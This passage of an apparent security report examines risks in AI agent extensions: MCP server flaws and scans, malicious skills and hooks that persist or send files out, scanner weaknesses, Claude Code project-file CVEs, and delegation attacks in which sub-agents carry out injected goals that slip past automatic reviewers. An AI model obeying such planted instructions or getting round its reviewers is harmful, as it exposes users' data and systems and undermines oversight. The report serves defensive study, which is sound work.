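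Google has confirmed its fix in an advisory, but the account of the other four comes from Mohiuddin. The researcher also says that five US federal servers still have open findings, including one for veterans' benefit claims. These cases show that organisations with large security teams can overlook the flaw, but not how common it is, because Mohiuddin was looking for it. *Otto Support*, by the security company Bishop Fox, describes further cases in a server for Atlassian products and in Microsoft's file converter MarkItDown.

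### The dataset of 24 disclosed flaws

He and colleagues searched the CVE catalogue for disclosures up to February 2026 and found 119 records that mentioned MCP. Of these, 72 were unrelated to the protocol, since MCP is also an abbreviation in chip packaging, industrial control and other fields. After also removing duplicates, passing mentions and incomplete entries, they had 24 validated flaws.

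Of the 24 flaws, seven were command injection, five were path traversal, and four allowed remote code execution in other ways. Eleven affected servers, eight affected clients, and five affected development kits. In 18 cases, the software did not check its input properly. None of the six flaws that the researchers examined closely needed a new attack technique.

The researchers rate 14 of the 24 flaws critical and seven high, or 87.5% in total. People are more likely to report and register serious flaws, so this doesn't mean that most flaws in MCP software are severe. The dataset also omits the Inspector flaw, although He and colleagues themselves describe it as critical, and none of its entries is labelled request forgery. The dataset is a good guide to mistakes that reviewers should look for, but a company can't use it to estimate how likely a particular server is to have one.

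### What the large scans examined

Researchers have also scanned MCP servers in bulk. Depending on the study, "server" means a folder of source code, an entry in a directory or a running service, so the results measure different things. Padilla summarises four earlier scans, and Muncaster reports a September 2026 study by OX Security, which sells software-security products.

| Study | What it examined | Method | What it measured or found |
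|---|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues | 1,899 open-source repositories | Analysis of code without running it | Signs of tool poisoning in 5.5% |
| VIPER-MCP | 39,884 GitHub repositories | Tracing input through code, with a language model drafting exploits | Routes from a caller's input to dangerous operations |
| Li and Gao | 67,057 registry entries | Matching text patterns | Tool definitions, sorted by safety category |
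| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live servers | Checking for sign-in | Tools exposed without authentication on 40.55% |
| Padilla | 414 live servers | Sending test calls | 68 flaws that passed a manual check |
| OX Security, reported by Muncaster | 15,465 servers in three registries | Checking where hostnames lead | Nearly 16% of hostnames outside the US, over 2% dead |

Analysis of source code can cover thousands of projects, but it doesn't show how someone has set up a running copy. Its results also depend heavily on what counts as a flaw. *MCP-in-SoS* (Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues, 2026) found at least one weakness in 191 of 222 Python repositories, or 86%. It counted patterns that analysis tools recognise, which an attacker may have no way to exploit. The Backslash study reported severe flaws in about 70 of 7,000 servers, or 1%.

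Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All* shows that many automated findings may be false. The security company had an AI agent search the code of about 19,000 servers, and the agent reported 17,558 flaws. A second agent running the same model removed obvious hallucinations, leaving just over 15,000. The researchers then gave a random 2,287 of these to a different model, which kept 438, or 19%. That model may have rejected some real flaws, but the two models' results differ too much for a company to rely on either without a manual review.

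Padilla's study is the only one of the six that called tools on running servers. In July 2026, it tested the servers for command injection, request forgery and other flaws. Its best-known figure is that 91.8% of the tested servers lacked OAuth, but a server without OAuth may still require an API key. Only one measurement round counted the servers that offered tools without any credential, and it found 106 of 464, or 23%. The scanner left out servers that rejected its first request for lack of a sign-in, so the sample favours open servers.

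OX Security found that more than a hundred of the 5,095 hostnames it checked no longer led anywhere, and some of the domains were for sale. A buyer could set up a server at the old address and receive calls from any assistant still configured to use it. OX also warns that MCP does not take geographic region into account, so an assistant could send a company's data to another country. A foreign server is a concern only if the company requires its data to stay in one country, and for a European company the problem could be an American server.

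The number of exposed servers is uncertain. Padilla cites a 1 May 2026 search of Censys, an internet-scanning service, that returned about 21,000 results. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, cites a Censys scan from late April that found 12,520. The total is unlikely to have grown by two-thirds within days, so the two searches probably counted different things. In December 2025 the security-ratings company Bitsight found roughly 1,000 exposed servers with no authorization controls, according to SiliconANGLE's *Model Context Protocol security risks grow as unsecured servers appear* (2025).

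Public servers probably differ a good deal from the ones enterprises run. Of the 464 servers in Padilla's third round, 193 had disappeared three days later, which suggests that many were experiments or temporary copies. A company's internal servers usually sit behind a firewall, where these scans can't find them, and local servers that use STDIO don't appear in live scans. Private servers may also be worse in some respects, because no outside researcher tests them.

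The source-code scans are more relevant to a company that copies open-source servers for its own use. Its firewall keeps strangers from calling the server, but an email can still carry a dangerous file name to a flawed tool. The company should check the exact server and version it plans to install, since it can learn little about one server from an average over thousands of public projects.

### The dispute over launching local servers

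To start a local server, the client runs a command from its settings, often one that downloads a package and executes it. In April 2026, OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* described this mechanism as a critical vulnerability at the core of MCP. Its argument runs as follows:

1. A product built on MCP lets someone influence the settings for a local server, for example through a web form.
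2. The official development kits run whatever command those settings contain.
3. The command runs even if it doesn't start an MCP server, as SecurityWeek reports. The user sees an error, but only after the command has run.
4. Every product that uses the kits inherits this behaviour.

OX Security says its research led to more than 30 disclosures and more than ten CVEs. It estimates that up to 200,000 servers are vulnerable and that the affected software has been downloaded more than 150 million times. These are estimates of exposure. A stranger can't exploit a product this way if its users can set commands only on their own computers.

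Anthropic called the behaviour "expected" and declined to change the protocol, according to Tom's Hardware. In a statement to OX, published in ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, Anthropic said that the attack "requires explicit user permission for the file change" and that the user can refuse. This seems to refer to an attack that alters a settings file, so it may not be Anthropic's full answer on the launch design. The company later updated its security policy to advise caution with STDIO adapters and to make developers responsible for securing their code.

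Anthropic has a good case about the mechanism itself. Starting another program is an ordinary function, and someone who can already edit the account manager's settings and run programs as her gains little from it. Penligent, a security-testing company, blames products that let users, web requests or models set the command. In the desktop application Dive, for example, a crafted link could add a server to the settings without sufficient confirmation (CVE-2026-23523). The developers fixed this by requiring stronger confirmation.

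OX's case is stronger on defaults. If dozens of teams make the same mistake with a shared kit, its maintainers can prevent more harm with one change than by asking each team to be careful. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* lists four changes that OX proposed:

- run only servers described in a manifest, not arbitrary commands
- block high-risk programs by default
- require developers to switch on a "dangerous mode" before they can use changeable inputs in a command
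- require marketplaces to verify signed security manifests

The dangerous-mode switch seems the best of these, because it would make developers notice the risk without preventing legitimate uses. Blocking programs would help less, because many local servers start through package runners such as `npx`, and a client that permits `npx` can still download and run a malicious package. "Design flaw" fairly describes the missing safeguard, but the ability to launch a program is not in itself a vulnerability. The protocol now belongs to the Agentic AI Foundation, so a change no longer depends on Anthropic alone.

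### New risks in the 2026-07-28 revision

The latest revision of the protocol removed session numbers, which an attacker could steal to impersonate a user. It also lets a server ask the user a question only while the server is handling a call from that user's client. Before the final release, Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri, researchers at the security company Akamai, welcomed both changes in *The New MCP Specification* but warned that developers would now have to build some protections themselves.

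Their main concern is that the client holds the record of a task in progress. Suppose the account manager asks the assistant to delete three duplicate contacts. The server checks that she may delete them, then returns a question and a text string called `requestState` that records the task. The client repeats the call with her answer and the string, so the server doesn't have to remember the first call. But a modified client could replace the three contacts in the string with others that she has no right to delete. If the server checked her rights only before asking the question, it would delete those contacts.

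Körbächer (2026), in *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests*, adds that a client could alter the string to skip the question. This helps an attacker less than it seems, because the client also reports the user's answer and could falsely report a yes.

The defence is to attach a code that only the server can compute:

```
requestState = state + HMAC(secret_key, state)
```

HMAC is a standard function that produces a different code if anyone changes the state. The server recomputes the code when the string comes back and rejects a mismatch. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) requires such protection wherever the state affects permissions, access to data or business rules. It also recommends that the protected part identify the user and the original request and expire quickly. These measures do not prevent a client from using the same string twice, so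 the server must also record when a one-time action, such as redeeming a voucher, has been completed.

But developers may get this wrong. The sample `requestState` in the May announcement of the Model Context Protocol release candidate was plain encoded text that anyone could decode and change. The example in the final specification is a protected string.

Kale raises the related problem that injected text could lead the model to reveal a handle, an identifier that a server returns for use in later calls. Kale therefore compares a handle to a credential, but the comparison holds only for a server that skips the recommended check of the caller's rights. The Agentic AI Foundation gives the same warning about handles that work as "a magic token with unlimited power".

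The specification requires servers to reject requests whose headers don't match the body, but older versions don't require this check. While those versions remain in use, a caller could name a permitted search in the header, which the gateway reads, and put a deletion in the body, which the server runs. The specification recommends, but doesn't require, that gateways check the protocol version and refuse requests whose headers the server won't validate.

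Zavodchik and colleagues describe several further risks:

- A server can have selected inputs copied into headers to help with routing. If a developer selects a customer's name or an access key, it may end up in the logs of every system on the way.
- A client can add its own claims to a request's `_meta` block, such as being an administrator. A careless server might believe them.
- MCP Apps, an extension that displays interactive panels in the assistant, could run a script that an attacker has stored in a record. The host must confine the panel, but the script could still show a false sign-in form there.
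- A caller could start many long background tasks and disconnect, which would leave the server to do the work.

These warnings about badly built servers are plausible, but Zavodchik and colleagues illustrate them with scenarios, not attacks on real systems. They also overstate one improvement by listing weak authentication among the risks that the revision removes. A server without any authentication still complies with the revision.

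The current version of the specification has several binding security requirements, including the rules on headers and protected state, although *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, a June 2026 draft (Syed, 2026), states that it has none. A buyer still has to test whether a server follows these requirements, because the protocol can't enforce them on its own.

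### A server without a sign-in that offers only public data

Suppose the sales company runs an MCP server that looks up firms in a public company register, and anyone can call it without signing in. Zhou's scan would count it among the servers that expose tools without authentication, and Padilla's would list it as having an authentication deficiency. But the missing sign-in doesn't expose any confidential data, because callers get only information that is already on the register's own website.

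Whether the server is safe depends on what else a caller can do with it. DINUM's server gives access to France's open data, but it still had a request-forgery flaw. If the register server fetches web pages and runs inside the sales company's network, the same flaw could let a stranger reach internal systems. A command-injection flaw could expose any keys stored on the machine, and many calls could overload the server or run up a bill.

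The company can reasonably leave out the sign-in if the server only reads the register, holds no credentials for other systems, can't reach the internal network and limits how often each caller can use it. Otherwise, a sign-in would reduce the number of people who could attack the server, but the company would still have to fix the underlying flaws, because an employee's assistant can sign in correctly and then pass on a harmful input.

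## Skills, commands and hooks: instructions and code installed as files

A company that runs no MCP servers can still install an outsider's instructions and code. Skills, commands and hooks are files that the host reads directly from a plugin, the user's settings or a project folder.

### Who starts each one

Skills, commands and hooks differ in who starts them, which affects what a hostile author can do with each. The sales plugin, for example, could also have a hook that records every email the assistant sends.

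| | Skill | Command | Hook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Brand voice | `/prospect-research` | Recording sent emails |
| Who starts it | The model | The user | An event |
| What it consists of | Instructions, sometimes with scripts | Instructions for one workflow | Code |
| What a hostile author gains | Influence over every task that matches the description | Influence over a task the user repeats | Code that runs at every matching event |
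| Whether the model can refuse | Yes | Yes | No |

Some extensions don't fit into one column. The model can start certain commands on its own, and a skill may contain code that the model never reviews. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) mentions skills that run commands while the host is preparing their text, before the model reads it.

### How a skill loads

A skill's folder contains a file named `SKILL.md` and, optionally, scripts and reference documents. The brand-voice skill might look like this:

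```
brand-voice/
  SKILL.md
  scripts/check_tone.py

SKILL.md:
  ---
  name: brand-voice
  description: House style for emails to customers
  ---
  Write short paragraphs and avoid jargon.
  Before finishing, run scripts/check_tone.py on the draft.
```

It loads in stages:

1. At the start of a session, the host puts the name and description of every installed skill into the model's context.
2. When a request seems to match a description, the model opens the full instructions.
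3. If the instructions call for it, the model runs a script or opens another file in the folder.

Loading only a brief description of each installed skill until the model opens it keeps the context short. But a hostile description can influence the model even in sessions where it never opens the skill, while a hostile script may stay out of view until it runs.

### Instructions the model should obey

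A skill consists of instructions that the user installed for the assistant to follow. Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) point out in *Skill-Inject* that this undermines the usual defences against injected text. A filter can look for instructions in material that should contain only data, such as a retrieved email, but in a skill it would have to work out which of many instructions is harmful.

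The host may also give a skill more authority than its author deserves. *SkillsMetric* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports that the software that runs skills typically inserts their text as a message from the user. The model then has no reliable way to tell the account manager's instructions from those of a stranger who wrote the skill.

### What the files can run

A skill's scripts normally run with the user's rights, like the rest of a plugin's code, and they can hide what the instructions do. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a presentation skill that requires a "backup" after every edit. The backup script sends the finished file to an outside server. The instructions or the script can look harmless when read alone, because a backup is a routine precaution and many legitimate skills also upload files.

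The host runs hooks without consulting the model, so a cautious model offers no protection against a hostile hook. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalSkillBench*, found a published skill that exploited this. Its set-up script added a hook to Claude Code's settings that fetched and ran the attacker's code in every later session, even if the user never used the skill again. Deleting the skill's folder would presumably leave the hook in place. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports skills that registered scheduled tasks on the computer for the same purpose, and these tasks remained after the skills were removed.

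Anthropic's Cowork shows users a plugin's components after installation, but they may not be able to review every file there. Anthropic states that the built-in viewer displays skill files only up to 1 MB, although Claude can use larger ones. A plugin installed in Cowork makes its skills available in ordinary chat and in Claude Code too. An account manager who adds the brand-voice skill for customer emails therefore also adds it to those two products.

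### How many published skills are malicious

Two widely quoted figures for the share of skills that are malicious seem to contradict each other. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 157 confirmed malicious skills among 98,380 collected, or 0.16%. Cisco wrote in March 2026 that attackers had planted over 800 malicious skills in the ClawHub registry, roughly 20% of its total.

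In January 2026, Liu and colleagues scanned all the skills from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, two sites that mainly index skills from public GitHub projects, for suspicious patterns. They ran the 4,287 skills this flagged in isolated containers with fake access keys, and watched for keys leaving the machine or other suspicious behaviour. Two researchers then reviewed by hand the 762 skills that triggered at least one warning sign. They counted a skill as malicious only if it did something harmful and appeared to do so on purpose. The researchers never ran the other 94,093 skills, so their count of 157 malicious skills is a minimum.

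ClawHub is a skill marketplace for OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant. Anyone could upload to it, and in early 2026 attackers did so in bulk in a campaign named ClawHavoc. The security company Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills in the registry and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of them from this campaign. Most contained instructions for the user to install a "prerequisite", which was malware.

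| Source | Where | Malicious skills | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Two indexes of public projects, January 2026 | 157 of 98,380 | 0.16% |
| Koi, first audit | ClawHub, early 2026 | 341 of 2,857 | 11.9% |
| Koi, update | ClawHub, 16 February 2026 | 824 of over 10,700 | Under 8% |
| Cisco | ClawHub, March 2026 | Over 800 | About 20% |
| Zhao, Wang and colleagues | ClawHub, later in 2026 | 627 of 66,157 | 0.9% |

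Cisco's count of 800 skills matches Koi's February update, but its claim that they made up a fifth of the registry does not. That share would mean ClawHub had about 4,000 skills, and by mid-February it had more than twice that. Cisco may have combined a later count with an earlier total. Its figures may instead come from a scan by the security company Bitdefender, which reported almost 900 malicious skills, nearly 20% of all packages.

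The number of malicious skills reported also depends heavily on definitions. Snyk's *Technical Report* (2026) confirmed only 76 by hand, mostly from ClawHub, and notes that the team didn't have time to review everything its scanner had flagged. It also counted republished copies separately. *MalSkills* (2026) scanned about 150,000 skills from seven registries, flagged 620 and confirmed 400.

Both headline figures can therefore be broadly right about the number of malicious skills, though Cisco's percentage is doubtful. Neither measures the chance that a company will install one, because a single attacker can upload hundreds of copies that nobody downloads. There are also few attackers. Guo and colleagues traced 81% of the 703 malicious skills they collected to two accounts, and Liu and colleagues attributed more than half of theirs to one actor who imitated well-known brands.

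Many of the ClawHub skills targeted cryptocurrency traders, but Koi also found 17 that claimed to connect to Gmail, Google Calendar and other office tools. An account manager might well search for one of these. A company that takes skills only from its own staff or a vendor's curated collection faces a different risk, which Liu and colleagues did not measure.

### How often agents follow a malicious skill

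Schmotz and colleagues tested what happens after someone installs a malicious skill. They inserted hostile instructions into 23 otherwise useful skills and paired them with ordinary requests, which gave 202 test cases. In 76, the instruction was plainly harmful, such as one to encrypt the user's files. In the other 126, the harm depended on context, such as whether the company had approved the server to which a backup was uploaded. The researchers ran the cases in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI.

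When the researchers gave no guidance on context-dependent instructions, the agents carried them out at rates ranging from 41% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 79% for Gemini 3 Flash. These figures include actions that may have been legitimate, such as making a backup as instructed. The researchers therefore added a company policy to the system prompt, either permitting or prohibiting the action, to make the right behaviour clear. The table gives average rates for three models.

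| Company policy | Hostile line in the instructions only | Hostile line also in the description |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8% | 64.5% |
| Prohibits the action | 26.1% | 43.7% |
| Permits the action | 43.1% | 50.1% |

A prohibition in the policy helped, but the agents still broke it about a quarter of the time. An extra sentence in the skill's description cancelled most of the benefit, probably because the description was already in the system prompt beside the policy. Permission didn't make the agents more willing to act, so a company can't count on them to follow its policy, whether it forbids or permits an action.

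Results for plainly harmful instructions varied even more. Haiku 4.5 carried out 8.5% of them, Claude Opus 4.5 15.9% and GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini 68.3%. Moving the harmful line to a different place in the file often changed the outcome, so an attacker who tries several positions would have a higher success rate than these figures. Attacks also worked more often when the harmful part was in a script. For context-dependent attacks, the success rate was 71.8% with a script and 53.8% without one, and the agent often ran the script without checking it first.

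All of these models now have successors that better resist malicious emails and web pages. That resistance may not carry over to skills, since developers achieved some of it by teaching models to distrust text that arrives through tools. A June 2026 benchmark, *SkillHarm*, found success rates of up to 86.3% in 879 attacks across 71 skills. Many of the unsuccessful attacks failed because the agent never engaged with the poisoned file, so a low success rate can mean that the agent didn't come across the attack. A slightly different request might have led it there.

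### What scanners miss

A company could scan each skill before allowing it. Guo and colleagues tested nine scanners in twelve configurations on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 popular ones that they assumed to be safe. They used a language model to generate 3,214 of the malicious skills, instructing it to cover 108 combinations of attack method, behaviour and hiding place. Each generated skill had to show its harmful behaviour in an isolated test environment. For attacks made only of text, the researchers used another model to judge the result, and they also accepted a skill if the test agent recognised the attack and refused.

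Sentry Skill Scanner, which used a language model alongside fixed rules, found 98.4% of the malicious skills but flagged 937 of the 4,000 safe ones. VirusTotal, a Google service that checks files with many antivirus programs, found only 21.6% of the malicious skills but flagged only four safe ones.

Malicious skills are rare in most registries, so false alarms quickly outnumber correct ones. Suppose a registry has 10,000 skills and 1% are malicious, close to the rate that Zhao, Wang and colleagues found in ClawHub. At the benchmark's error rates, the scanners would perform as follows:

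| Scanner | Malicious skills found, of 100 | Safe skills flagged, of 9,900 | Alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, with language model | 98 | About 2,320 | 4% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 87 | About 1,530 | 5% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 29 | About 200 | 12% |
| VirusTotal | 22 | About 10 | 69% |

VirusTotal does much better on attacks that people have published. It found 87.9% of the 703 real samples, because most of them delivered recognisable malware through a fake prerequisite. According to Unit 42, ClawHub now uses VirusTotal to screen skills. This should stop many repeats of that campaign, but it would do little against an attacker who steals access keys without installing malware, because VirusTotal found only 9.1% of the real samples in that category.

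Attacks written in plain language are harder for most scanners to detect. AI-Infra-Guard found 99.2% of the skills with malicious code but only 74.8% of those with malicious instructions. Sentry still found 97.6% of the skills with malicious instructions, though its false alarms are a weakness. Guo and colleagues' detailed results therefore don't support the claim in their abstract that even the strongest scanner "collapses" on such instructions.

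Chen and colleagues examined why scanners that never run a skill have these gaps. Their scanner, SkillsMetric, looks for dangerous commands, encoded data, unusual combinations of software libraries, and routes from sensitive files to the network. It also compares a skill's stated purpose with what its code does. They tested it on 2,000 real skills and 266 malicious ones they had made.

The scanner found 92.9% of the skills that sent data out, because such code has to read something and then contact another machine. It found none of the 11 skills that destroyed files, because deleting a folder looks the same in an attack as in a clean-up script. It caught only five of 12 prompt injections, and those five contained code. The samples are too small for precise rates, but the reason for the failures applies beyond these samples, since whether deleting a folder is harmful depends on which folder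 it is and what the user wanted.

The researchers then scanned the instruction files of 138,133 published skills. Most of the highest-scoring skills were legitimate security tools, which contain dangerous commands because they need them to function.

An attacker can also test a skill against public scanners before releasing it. Judson and Hess reported in *The sorry state of skill distribution* (June 2026) that they had bypassed ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners used by the registry skills.sh. A scan can catch crude attacks, but a clean result doesn't show that a skill is safe.

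### Project files that started code in Claude Code

Hooks and server settings can also arrive without a plugin. Programmers share projects as folders of files, and Claude Code reads its settings from some of those files. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, February 2026) disclosed how an attacker could use these files to run commands on a developer's computer. The developer only had to download a project and open it in Claude Code. The researchers, from the security company Check Point, had reported the flaws to Anthropic before publishing.

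| What the project file could do | When it took effect | Anthropic's fix |
|---|---|---|
| Run a hook at the start of a session | Right after the user chose to trust the project, with no further question | Version 1.0.87, September 2025 |
| Start an MCP server (CVE-2025-59536) | Before the user had agreed to trust the project | A patch in October 2025 that makes servers wait for the trust dialog |
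| Redirect requests containing the user's Anthropic access key to an attacker (CVE-2026-21852) | Before the trust dialog appeared | In place by version 2.0.65 |

The blog post *git clone && Enjoy Your New Backdoor* (2026) gives the date of the hook fix, and Forkast gives the version that closed the access-key flaw. Check Point warns that the third flaw could affect more than one developer, because an attacker with a single stolen key could read, change or delete colleagues' files in a shared workspace.

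None of these attacks involved the model, because the host acted on the files as part of its start-up.

The fixes stop a project from starting code before the user decides whether to trust it, but the project can still start code once the user agrees. In May 2026 Adversa AI's *TrustFall* showed that a project's files could approve the project's own MCP server, which starts with the user's full rights as soon as the user accepts the trust dialog. The researchers found similar behaviour in Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and GitHub Copilot CLI. Anthropic declined to treat this as a vulnerability, on the grounds that a user who trusts a project also accepts its settings.

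Anthropic's position would be stronger if the dialog told users what they were accepting. According to Adversa AI, an earlier version warned about MCP servers, but version 2.1 replaced that warning with a general safety check that doesn't mention the servers. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* reports that in most cases the preselected answer is "yes". A developer who wants to look at a job applicant's sample project may press Enter without realising that this starts a program.

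The sales company's account managers probably never open such projects, but its developers may. The company should therefore treat an assistant's settings files in an outside project as code and have someone read them before anyone opens the project.

### A supplier's skill that copies the supplier

Suppose a packaging supplier gives the sales company's purchasing team a skill for writing order summaries. One line in the skill tells the assistant to copy the supplier on every order summary it sends. A scanner is unlikely to flag the skill, because it contains no code and the recipient is a genuine business partner.

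"Every order summary" includes orders from other suppliers, which would show the packaging firm what its competitors charge. Copies of the firm's own order summaries would reveal little, because it already knows what the company has ordered from it, and they could help catch mistakes.

Existing definitions each cover part of the problem. Liu and colleagues require both a harmful behaviour and signs of intent before they call a skill malicious. Ou, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLLITE*, ask whether a skill's stated purpose needs the behaviour, although they don't treat every unexpected behaviour as an attack. Schmotz and colleagues show that the same instruction can be right or wrong depending on what the organisation has authorised. Together, these suggest the following distinctions:

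| | Feature | Oversight | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the supplier discloses | The copying, before installation | Little or nothing | Nothing, or something misleading |
| Which summaries it wants | Those of its own orders | Those of its own orders, but the wording covers all | Those of competitors' orders too |
| What the company has agreed to | The copying | Nothing, or only copies of the supplier's own orders | Nothing |

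The line is a feature only if someone at the company who can approve sharing competitors' prices knows about it and accepts it. Installing the skill isn't enough, because the employee who installed it may not have read the line and may have no right to share those prices.

If the line is the only evidence, the fairest conclusion is that it was an oversight. Whoever wrote it may have been thinking only of the supplier's own orders. That conclusion would change if there were signs of concealment, such as an instruction to use blind copy or not to mention the extra recipient, or if the supplier put the line back after the company had objected.

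Competitors' prices leak whether or not the supplier intended it, though the intent affects whether the company should trust the supplier's other skills. The company should therefore limit the line to the supplier's own orders or remove it, and find out which summaries have already been sent. Even an agreed feature can start leaking internal cost targets if the purchasing team later adds them to its summaries.

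## Sub-agents: what is handed over when work is delegated

An assistant that has loaded a supplier's skill or read a stranger's email can pass part of its task to a sub-agent, and it may pass on text from the skill or email as well.

### Tool calls, sub-agents and other companies' agents

A sub-agent is a second model instance with its own context and tools. In Claude Code, the main agent starts one with a tool call, so a delegation and an ordinary tool call can look alike in a log. But while a call to `find_account` runs a program whose steps a developer fixed in advance, a call to the web-research sub-agent starts another model, which decides what to search for and which pages to open. Text on those pages can influence that model.

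The company has even less control over an agent run by another organisation. If Harrow Freight had a purchasing agent, the account manager's assistant could send it a question, but the sales company couldn't choose the agent's tools or read its instructions.

| | Tool call | Sub-agent | Another organisation's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides the steps | A developer, in advance | A model, during the task | A model that someone else runs |
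| Who sets its tools | The server's builder | The company or the plugin's author | The other organisation |
| Whose access it uses | Usually the user's | Usually the user's | Its operator's |
| What the company can inspect | The call and the result | The task, each call and the result | The request and the reply |

### A delegation, step by step

Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, part of the documentation for Claude Code, describes what the host passes to a sub-agent. For the research part of `/prospect-research`, the process would run like this:

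1. The main agent compares the task with the descriptions of the available sub-agents. It picks the research sub-agent and writes a task message, such as "Find news from the past year about Harrow Freight".
2. The host may check the message. In Claude Code's auto mode, where a second model approves actions in the user's place, this check compares the task with what the user wanted, as InfoQ (2026) reports.
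3. The host starts a new context. It contains the sub-agent's own system prompt, the task message and usually the standing instructions that the user or company keeps in files. The host also provides a list of tools.
4. The sub-agent works through the task, and the host carries out its tool calls.
5. The sub-agent writes a final report, which the host adds to the main agent's context. The pages it read stay behind.

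Each step passes on something different:

| | Task message | New context and tools | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | None of its own, but the sub-agent treats it as direction | The main agent's tools, unless the definition narrows them | None |
| Memory | Whatever the main agent writes down | Standing instructions, but not the conversation | What the sub-agent chose to report |
| Instructions | The main agent's version of the request | The system prompt from the sub-agent's author | Ideally none, though text from a page may read like one |

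The table leaves out responsibility because it never passes to the sub-agent. The people who chose the sub-agent's tools and set its task still have to answer for what it does, though delegation can make it harder for them to find out what it did. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *SemaClaw* that loosely structured agent systems often lack a traceable record and don't confine a failure to the part where it occurred.

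A sub-agent's authority depends heavily on whether its definition includes a tool list. Without one, it inherits nearly all the main agent's tools by default. Sub-agents normally run in the background, where the host removes more of the built-in tools but leaves every MCP tool. A research sub-agent without a tool list would therefore have access to the mailbox and the customer database as well as the web.

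Approving a sub-agent's request can also give the main agent permission. When a background sub-agent needs approval, the user sees the request in the main session. Anthropic states that if she grants it for the rest of the session, the grant also covers the main agent. An account manager who means to give only the research sub-agent access to one website may therefore give the whole assistant access to it.

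The memory row has an exception called a fork, a sub-agent that starts with the entire conversation and the same tools as its parent. Since version 2.1.302, Claude Code has let the model start forks on its own by default. Forking saves the main agent from explaining the background, but it also hands over every email and record already in the conversation.

### How a stranger's text can gain standing

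The instruction hierarchy that developers train into models ranks text roughly in this order:

```
tool result  <  user's message  <  system prompt
```

Delegation can move text up this order:

1. A mailbox search returns a stranger's email. The host labels it as a tool result, so the main agent treats it with some suspicion.
2. The main agent writes a task message and repeats a sentence from the email in it.
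3. The host puts the task message where a user's request would normally go.
4. The sub-agent has learned to follow users more readily than tool results.
5. It therefore gives the stranger's sentence more weight than the main agent did, although no person has approved it.

The argument depends on step 2, which can fail if the main agent recognises the attack or leaves the sentence out of its summary. But the attacker needs less from the main agent than in an ordinary injection, because the main agent only has to delegate, which it does routinely, and doesn't have to do anything harmful itself.

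A label such as "written by another agent" would correct the false impression that a user wrote the message. But the label would apply to the whole message, as a "tool result" label does on an email, so it wouldn't show which parts to follow.

### The same goals, with and without delegation

*When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, August 2026) tested this argument on six programming assistants. The attacker had 13 goals, including stealing an access key, deleting a database and gaining remote control of the computer. The user asked for help setting up a small to-do application whose files the attacker controlled. The harmful code was in plain view, so a model that opened it could see what it did.

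The researchers first tried three known kinds of injection that addressed the main agent directly, making up to ten attempts with each. They then used project files that led the main agent to delegate the harmful step.

| Host and model | Goals reached by direct injection | Goals reached through a sub-agent | Share of delegation attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 0 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 31.7% |
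| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 0 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 100% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 61.7% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3.7 Max | 1 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 61.7% |
| Kimi, Kimi 3 | 0 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 64.9% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 72.5% |

In these runs, the assistants could act without review. Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code also offer an automatic reviewer, a second model that approves or blocks each risky action. With the reviewer on, direct injection achieved none of the 13 goals in any of the three assistants, but delegation still achieved all 13 in each. In one Codex run, the reviewer rated an action as high risk but approved it, saying the user had explicitly agreed. The supposed agreement came from the main agent, which had passed on text from the attacker's file.

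The table doesn't isolate the effect of the user label, because the delegation attacks also used different wording. Claude Code tended to refuse more direct versions of the misleading text, so the researchers split it between two files. Two Codex runs are a better comparison because both involved the same request to start a server. In the direct run, the main agent read the server's code, saw that it would let outsiders run commands, and refused, but in the delegated run the sub-agent started the server straight away.

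The label may not fully explain even this case. The main agent refused after inspecting the code, whereas the sub-agent skipped the inspection, perhaps because it assumed that whoever set the task had already done it. The reviewer's mistake is clearer evidence, because the reviewer gave the supposed approval as its reason.

In the attack that He and colleagues describe, the main agent follows an instruction from an untrusted file. This is prompt injection in the ordinary sense of the term, although they say the attack doesn't rely on it. Unlike a typical injected instruction, this one looks harmless when the main agent reads it.

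The researchers also used a first attack to install a new sub-agent definition. The host then loaded its text as a system prompt, which put it at the top of the instruction order. When the definition stated the harmful behaviour openly, the sub-agents reached 55 of 117 goals across the nine configurations, and Claude Code refused every time. When the definition only referred to a separate script, they reached all 117. An organisation that uses Claude Code can make this attack harder by deploying its own sub-agent definitions, which take precedence over any with the same name in a user's or project's folder.

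Removing sub-agents would still leave other routes for attack. Some hosts let an agent save a goal or schedule a task, and later present the saved text as a user's message. The researchers tested four such features in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, and each one allowed all 13 attacks.

The study covered programming tools that can run commands, so its success rates don't carry over to an office assistant whose sub-agents can only search the web. It does show that an automatic reviewer can fail if the host gives it false information about who requested what. Anthropic describes two classifiers for hand-offs in auto mode. One runs at delegation and can block the task, and the other runs when the sub-agent returns and only warns. The first is in the right place, because the main agent's context still shows where the text came from. But the classifier sees only the user's messages and the agent's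 tool calls, not the tool results, so it can judge whether a task fits the user's request but can't detect that a sentence in the task came from an email.

### What a child may inherit

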